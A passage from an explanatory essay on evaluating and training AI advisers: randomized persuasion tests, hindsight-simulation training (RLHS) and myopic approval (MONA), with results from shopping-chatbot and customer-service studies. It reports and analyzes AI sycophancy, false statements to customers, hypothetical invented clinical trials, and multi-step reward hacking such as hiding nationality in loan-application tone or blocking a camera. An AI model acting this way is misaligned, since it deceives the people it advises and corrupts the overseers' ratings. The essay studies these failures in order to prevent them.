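A tester can instead randomly assign some patients to use the AI and others not to, then ask both groups the same questions about what they find acceptable. Suppose 70 per cent of the AI's users think it acceptable to exaggerate the dangers of an illness to get a patient's attention, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Unless chance explains the gap, the AI has changed its users' standards. The tester can also describe how the AI treated its users and ask the patients who didn't use it to judge that treatment.

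This comparison shows that the AI has changed people's standards, but not whether it has made those standards worse. Counting every difference against the AI assumes that people's standards develop well without it. They may not, since advertisements, relatives and other AI systems influence people too. Carroll and colleagues similarly criticize the natural-shifts rule because it excludes any chance that an AI might improve on how a person would have developed anyway.

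It helps to add a third group, who learn about the illness from a source that most experts consider fair. If the AI's users end up with standards like this group's, the AI may simply have informed them. If their standards differ from those of both other groups, the tester has a stronger reason to examine what the AI told them.

### Correction from a source the AI did not choose

If the AI has changed whom the patient trusts, her choice of expert may only reflect its influence. The tester should choose the expert, or ask her to name one before she talks to the AI. The expert also has to form an opinion independently, because a second doctor who asks the same AI adds very little.

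An independent expert can still fail to correct her if the AI has taught her to distrust all such experts. The tester should therefore record her trust in the expert before and after her conversation with the AI. If her trust has fallen and she then ignores the expert's criticism, the tester can see that the AI made the criticism less effective before she heard it.

A fall in the patient's trust in the expert may be justified. For example, the AI might have told her, truthfully, that the expert receives money from the maker of the established treatment. This remedy assumes that someone can check such claims and that a competent, disinterested expert exists. As with a rebutter, the tester could show the patient how well the expert did on cases with known answers. She could then base her trust on that record rather than on what the AI said, although she would still have to trust the tester's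 choice of cases.

### Persuading people in opposite directions

Rawls's two converts suggest an experiment. The tester takes people whose confidence in an invented treatment starts at 50 and randomly assigns each person to an AI that argues for it or an AI that argues against it. Confidence rises to 80 in the first group and falls to 20 in the second. Both groups then get the same complete evidence, the same corrections of false claims and the same amount of time to think.

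If they end at 55 and 50, their earlier conversations hardly matter any more, but if they end at 70 and 30, two-thirds of the gap remains. Suppose the groups are the same size, everyone ends close to their group's average, and 80 per cent of each group say their confidence is about right. The evidence cannot support both 70 and 30, so at least 40 per cent of all participants are endorsing a belief the evidence does not support. The tester can conclude this without knowing which group is wrong.

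The question has to be about the belief rather than the change. The two groups had heard different things, so members of both might correctly say that they responded reasonably to what they had heard at the time.

Costello and colleagues came close to this design in their conspiracy experiments, but they debriefed only one of the two groups, so the groups never had the same information.

Even full convergence would not prove that the AI systems had left people's standards intact. If both systems taught their users to distrust doctors, the two groups could agree and both be wrong. A third group that read the same evidence without talking to either AI would help to reveal this.

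The experiment also assumes that well-informed people should reach the same conclusion. That is reasonable for a question about the effect of a treatment, but much less so for a value judgement, such as whether to put one's parents or one's career first. If two groups get opposite advice from two AI systems and both are content a year later, it is possible that neither group made a mistake, but their contentment is no evidence that either AI advised them well.

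## Training AI systems on hindsight feedback

A developer can also train an AI on hindsight ratings, rewarding it for advice that people still like once they know how things went. Flaws in the ratings matter more in training than in testing, because they change how the AI behaves rather than only misleading the people who read the results. If people later approve of some kinds of influence that don't deserve it, training may teach the AI to use them.

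The main proposal of this kind is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which Liang and colleagues proposed in January 2025. The abstract of the version published in *Findings of ACL 2026* describes the same settings and conclusions. In an earlier version, Liang and colleagues attributed the benefit simply to delaying the feedback, but in later versions they attributed it to separating the feedback from predictions the AI may have influenced. The later explanation is better, because a patient who waits six months and learns nothing new will still judge the AI by what it told her.

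### Foresight value and hindsight value

RLHS starts from a definition of how well things go for a person after she takes advice. Her utility is

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is what she does, and θ stands for her preferences. The reward r measures how good each step is for her. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The sum runs from the end of the conversation to N steps afterwards.

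Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so somebody has to estimate it. Write z for her state of mind at that point, and EU(s, z; θ) for the utility she can expect if the facts are s and she acts as a person in that state of mind would. Liang and colleagues define two estimates:

- foresight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from her own beliefs, b(s | z)
- hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from a world model's beliefs, P_W(s)

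A world model generates the simulated outcomes. The two formulas differ only in whose beliefs about the facts they use. An immediate rating reflects foresight value, so the AI can raise the rating by changing the rater's beliefs.

Suppose switching treatments is worth +1 to the patient if the newer treatment is better for her and −1 if it is worse, and staying on the established one is worth 0. After hearing about the invented trial, she is 80 per cent confident that the newer treatment is better and decides to switch. The foresight value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Based on a world model with the full trial record, the chance that it is better is only 30 per cent, so the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the AI had given her a fair account, she would have stayed at 30 per cent and kept her old treatment, which is worth 0 by either estimate. The invented trial therefore scores higher than the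 fair account on foresight value but lower on hindsight value.

### From advice to a trained model

Liang and colleagues applied this to chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. For the shopping chatbot, each round of the procedure has five steps.

1. A simulated customer asks about three products, and the chatbot answers from its private table of their features.
2. A language model playing the customer reasons in writing and then chooses one of the products or none.
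3. The world model simulates the outcome, such as the customer finding that her new television lacks 8K resolution.
4. The evaluator, who knows the outcome and the conversation, compares this service with that of another store and says which was more satisfactory.
5. The developer updates the chatbot to favour the kind of service the evaluator preferred.

The researchers tried two standard algorithms for the update. One, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), relies on a reward model, as RLHF usually does. The chatbot generates new replies, the reward model predicts their scores, and PPO adjusts the chatbot in small steps towards the replies with higher scores. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the original chatbot.

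Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. For each pair of replies, it reduces the loss

−log σ(λ log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − λ log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)])

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), y₊ is the reply the evaluator preferred and y₋ is the other one. The new chatbot gives a reply the probability π, and the original gave it π₀. Reducing the loss makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other, and λ controls how strongly the algorithm holds the chatbot to its starting point.

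Each shop scenario used one of ten product categories and gave every product a price and eight features, some of which were unspecified in the chatbot's table. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept 1,200 further examples for testing. The chatbots were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, two small models from Meta. A larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model.

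### Keeping the advice out of the simulated outcome

The method works only if the world model does not treat the AI's advice as evidence about the facts. The advice can affect what the patient decides, but it must not affect how well the treatment works. If the world model is given the conversation, it might treat the invented trial as real and simulate a recovery. The hindsight value would then be 0.6 instead of −0.4, and training would again reward the AI for inventing the trial.

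Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. This is easy for a shop where a table lists every product's features. But a patient may have told the AI about symptoms that are recorded nowhere else, so a developer would have to give the world model her final decision and what she said about herself, while removing everything the AI said about the treatments.

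The researchers argue that mistakes in the world model give the AI no reason to distort its advice, because nothing the AI says can change them. They are right that the AI cannot change these mistakes, but it can still benefit from them. If the world model wrongly puts the newer treatment's chance of being better at 60 per cent, persuading the patient to switch earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while leaving her on her current treatment earns nothing. The risk is greater when one model serves as both adviser and world model, because it might recommend a useless remedy in good faith and then simulate the patient's recovery.

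The separation also doesn't extend to the evaluator's judgment of the outcome, because she remembers the conversation. Suppose the AI told the patient that exhaustion would mean the treatment was working. The world model, which was not given this remark, correctly simulates exhaustion and no improvement in her blood tests. If she sees only the exhaustion, she may take it as good news. The AI would then have influenced her hindsight rating without influencing the simulated outcome.

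### How far ahead to look

No simulation can run for ever, so Liang and colleagues calculate how much evaluators lose by stopping after N steps. Suppose the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max. The difference in utility between two AI systems, as estimated from N steps, is then off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10. The error is at most 9 at N = 0, which the researchers equate with ordinary RLHF. This bound falls to about 3.1 at N = 10 and 0.05 at N = 50.

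A second result uses this to bound how often the evaluator chooses the better of two options. It assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses the better option with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in value and β is how reliably she chooses the better one. If β and the true Δ are both 1, she would choose correctly 73 per cent of the time with unlimited hindsight. With N = 10, the theorem guarantees only that she chooses correctly between 11 and 98 per cent of the time. With N = 50, the range is 72 to 74 per cent.

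Much here depends on the discount. If each step is a month and γ = 0.9, a harm five years away gets less than 1/500 of the weight of the same harm today. A patient who cares more about the future might have a discount of 0.99. The largest possible total would then be 100, and the error at N = 50 could still be about 60.

The proof assumes that simulated outcomes match real ones, so the bound covers the error from stopping the simulation early but not errors in the world model. It also assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed. If the AI changes them, as it changed the patient's attitude to tiredness, a longer horizon does not bring the evaluator closer to her original standards.

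### What happened in the simulated shops

These are the results for Llama-2-7b. True utility again ranges from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to a maximum of 1, with 0 for buying nothing. The researchers rescaled the satisfaction ratings to the same range.

| Algorithm | Feedback during training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
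| PPO | Hindsight, weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The lowest possible customer score is −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something unsuitable, and they gave nearly perfect ratings. With immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new replies and can keep finding ones that please customers. With hindsight feedback, the average customer did slightly better than if she had bought nothing.

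The weaker world model was the chatbot's own underlying model, and it simulated outcomes less accurately. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, a difference that could be chance given the reported spread. This is encouraging, but checking whether a television has a listed feature is much easier than predicting the course of an illness.

The effects of training on shopping tasks also carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8b on TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. They report that its average accuracy on questions about hallucination, or made-up content, was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback. A measure of how much its answers shifted with the user's stated preferences was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight feedback. These changes are modest,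 but they suggest that the hindsight-trained chatbot learned more than how to describe televisions accurately.

### What happened with people

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8b, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each person got a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

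| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either one. Their hindsight ratings were clearly different. Immediate ratings were also more informative for the hindsight-trained chatbot, since people who rated it higher tended to have made better purchases. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship for the other chatbot.

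The reported p-values are extremely small, about 4 in 100 million for the hindsight ratings. They probably overstate the certainty, because the 100 people in each group were reacting to a small set of replies that the chatbots had generated in advance for only ten shopping scenarios. A different ten scenarios might have produced a larger or smaller gap, although the researchers report that the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the ten they used.

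### How far this evidence reaches

A language model supplied the feedback that trained these chatbots, although people took part in evaluating them. To check the model's feedback, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people and asked which of two stores they preferred. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and it matched people's purchasing decisions 95 per cent of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to show perfect agreement, since a model that agreed with the majority 75 per cent of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts. Comparing the model only with the majority also hides disagreement, because a 16–14 split counts the same as a unanimous vote.

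Customers who didn't buy anything received no further information, so their second rating was in effect another immediate one. Like any selective debriefing, this misses one kind of bad advice. If a chatbot falsely says that no television has 8K resolution, it will lose the sale, but the customer will never find out that it misled her.

A less obvious failure is that the chatbot can mislead a buyer about the products she turned down. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot told her that only the $950 model did. She bought it, and it had adjustable racks, so the outcome gave her no reason to complain. Her true utility was 770/950, or about 0.81. The researchers describe this as withholding information, but the chatbot's statement was false. They attribute the problem to partial hindsight,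 in which the customer does not learn about the other items. They also tested "oracle hindsight", which reveals everything.

A simulator could also show what would have happened after the other choice. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* does something similar for AI agents running a simulated business.

The 2026 paper describes restoring the business to its saved state from one morning and running four continuations with the same history and the same future random events. A developer could likewise simulate the patient on both treatments with the same random events, which no real trial can do for a single person. The comparison would be reliable only if the simulator were accurate.

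For studying uncheckable persuasion, the largest gap is that the shop hid facts from customers but never gave them an argument they couldn't follow. Once a customer learns that her television lacks 8K resolution, she can judge the advice herself. A patient who reads that a simulated version of her got better has to trust the world model's prediction. If experts disagree about the statistical adjustment, the simulated recovery reflects just one opinion about it, even though it is presented as a result. Real outcomes would avoid this problem, but they arrive slowly and depend on luck.

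Most other recent "hindsight" training methods are for agents that carry out tasks. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a teacher model reassesses an agent's action in light of its consequence, and the agent learns from that reassessment. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses hindsight to train agents on long tasks. Neither method relies on a person's later judgement of advice.

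### Satisfaction and success in customer service

A study of AI customer-service agents also supports the premise that satisfaction can be a poor guide to success. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between these agents and simulated customers. Of the conversations rated as satisfying, 57.5 per cent had failed to complete the customer's task, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3 per cent). The highest-rated conversation from the deliberately weakened agents broke off halfway through the task.

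An AI judge that could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions did better. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2 per cent had failed, but only 20.0 per cent of those this judge approved had failed. Of those approved by an AI judge that saw neither, 32.7 per cent had failed. The two judges also had different instructions, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference.

These figures depend on an automatic check of whether the task succeeded, and that check can be wrong. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had people play the customers in an earlier version of the same benchmark. These people considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations scored as failures successful, and 33 per cent of those scored as successes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues treat such disagreement as a problem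 with the check, whereas Bodhwani and colleagues treat it as a problem with satisfaction.

 

A customer's judgment and a strict check can each be right in different cases. A customer can tell whether an agent was helpful but may not notice that it booked the wrong fare, and a strict check can reject a solution that the customer was happy with. Showing evaluators an outcome, as RLHS does, therefore helps only if the outcome reflects what the person wanted.

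### Rewarding foresight instead

Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued for moving in the other direction. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry about an AI that takes many steps and learns to use the early ones to corrupt the evaluation of the later ones. They call this multi-step reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages it, because the AI chooses each action to maximise

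reward now + expected future rewards

Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval now

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from setting up a favourable evaluation later.

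In one test of MONA, an AI rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learned to describe the same finances in a warmer or cooler tone depending on nationality and then to base its decision on that tone, but it did not learn to do this with MONA.

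The researchers then based the approval on outcomes, and the hidden hints came back. They gave each rewritten application to a copy of the AI that was no longer being trained, and rewarded the rewriting according to the copy's loan decision. This setup resembles RLHS, in which a simulated person also reads the AI's words and makes a decision that determines the reward. If a misleading tone leads the person to a choice with a good outcome, hindsight feedback rewards the tone as well as the choice.

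Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the AI continues | Rules out good plans the overseer cannot understand |
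| Asks a prediction market or a research team | They may foresee a high reward without saying that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The AI may nudge the overseer into completing the cheat |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | Much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Watches the real outcome | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

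RLHS is probably closest to having the overseer finish the task in a simulator, with a simulated customer in the overseer's place.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to miss some excellent strategies that people can't recognise in advance, and they don't recommend it for current systems. MONA also needs a good overseer. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a toy problem in which an AI can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original researchers' data, ordinary reinforcement learning led to this cheating 91.5 per cent of the time, and MONA with a perfect overseer never did. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, the best version still did not cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with the perfect overseer. His training runs were very short, so longer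 ones might do better.

### The replies on each side

The case for hindsight feedback is that approving an action in advance requires predicting how it will turn out, and a persuasive AI can corrupt that prediction. Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a MONA-trained AI still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well, and that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy in a single reply. An AI can also invent a trial in a single reply, so MONA may not prevent that either.

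They answer that single-step cheating is usually easier to detect, and that developers should deal with it by other means, such as helping overseers evaluate difficult answers. They discuss RLHS and consider foresight feedback, combined with such methods, safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. But if nobody can evaluate the difficult answer, this approach doesn't solve the original problem.

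An example with hypothetical scores shows which response each kind of training would favour. The AI can give the patient a fair account, give the same account but add that exhaustion means the treatment is working, or make up a clinical trial.

| What the AI says | Overseer's approval at the time | Patient's rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fair account | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fair account plus the remark about exhaustion | 0.5 | 0.8 |
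| Invented trial | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Training on approval favours the invented trial, while training on later ratings favours the remark about exhaustion. Either method can be corrected by supplying the information it lacks. An overseer who searched the trial register would score the invention very low, and a blood test would remove the remark's advantage.

The developer could also set each reply's reward to the lower of its two scores. The fair account would then win with 0.6, against 0.5 and 0.3 for the other replies. This works here because each evaluator catches what the other misses, but a reply that fooled both would still win. Farquhar and his co-authors would have reason to object that any dependence on the later rating gives the AI some incentive to influence it.

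The case for hindsight feedback is stronger in a single consultation about hidden facts, because one misleading reply can do the damage and the facts can later expose it. If an AI advises the same patient for months, approval in advance looks safer, because the AI has many chances to influence how she will later rate its advice. That approval has to come from an overseer who understands the advice, and the patient can't fill that role herself.

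### How closely simulated users match real ones

RLHS relies on a simulated person to act on the advice and judge it. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. They combined six measures of similarity into a score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

Simulated customers were more cooperative than real ones and gave more information up front. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages, and people were polite in 15.3 per cent of theirs. The AI agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. More capable models were reliably more realistic only within OpenAI's GPT series.

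The simulators' judgements also differed from people's. GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and willingness to use it again, but was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. In RLHS, the evaluator compares two services, so generosity is harmful only if it favours one of them. Bodhwani and colleagues found that AI judges gave agents from their own model family an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three sets of tests for simulators all failed to detect a simulator that favoured a particular agent, even though this changed the agents' rankings.

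Some people are also harder to simulate than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. An agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. An adviser trained on simulated patients might therefore serve some real patients worse than its average score suggests.

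Researchers are developing better user simulators. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, compared simulated conversations with the real ones they were meant to reproduce, and used the differences to improve the written description of each user. After ten rounds, an AI judge's rating of the simulations' faithfulness had risen from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators on real conversations to rate an assistant at every turn, and used those ratings as rewards for training assistants.

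However, the problem that RLHS addresses would remain even with more realistic simulations. A perfectly realistic simulated patient would believe in the invented trial and give the AI a perfect immediate rating, just as the real patient did. In RLHS, she must decide as the real patient would, then judge the result with information that the real patient did not have.

Zhou and colleagues recommend checking simulations against a smaller set of real interactions that covers easy and hard tasks. A developer using RLHS could follow real patients until their outcomes are known and compare their hindsight ratings with the simulated ones. If the simulation predicts 80 per cent approval but the true rate is 70 per cent, the developer would need about 140 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The developer should keep these patients' ratings out of training, because ratings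 the AI has been trained on no longer provide an independent check on whether the training worked.
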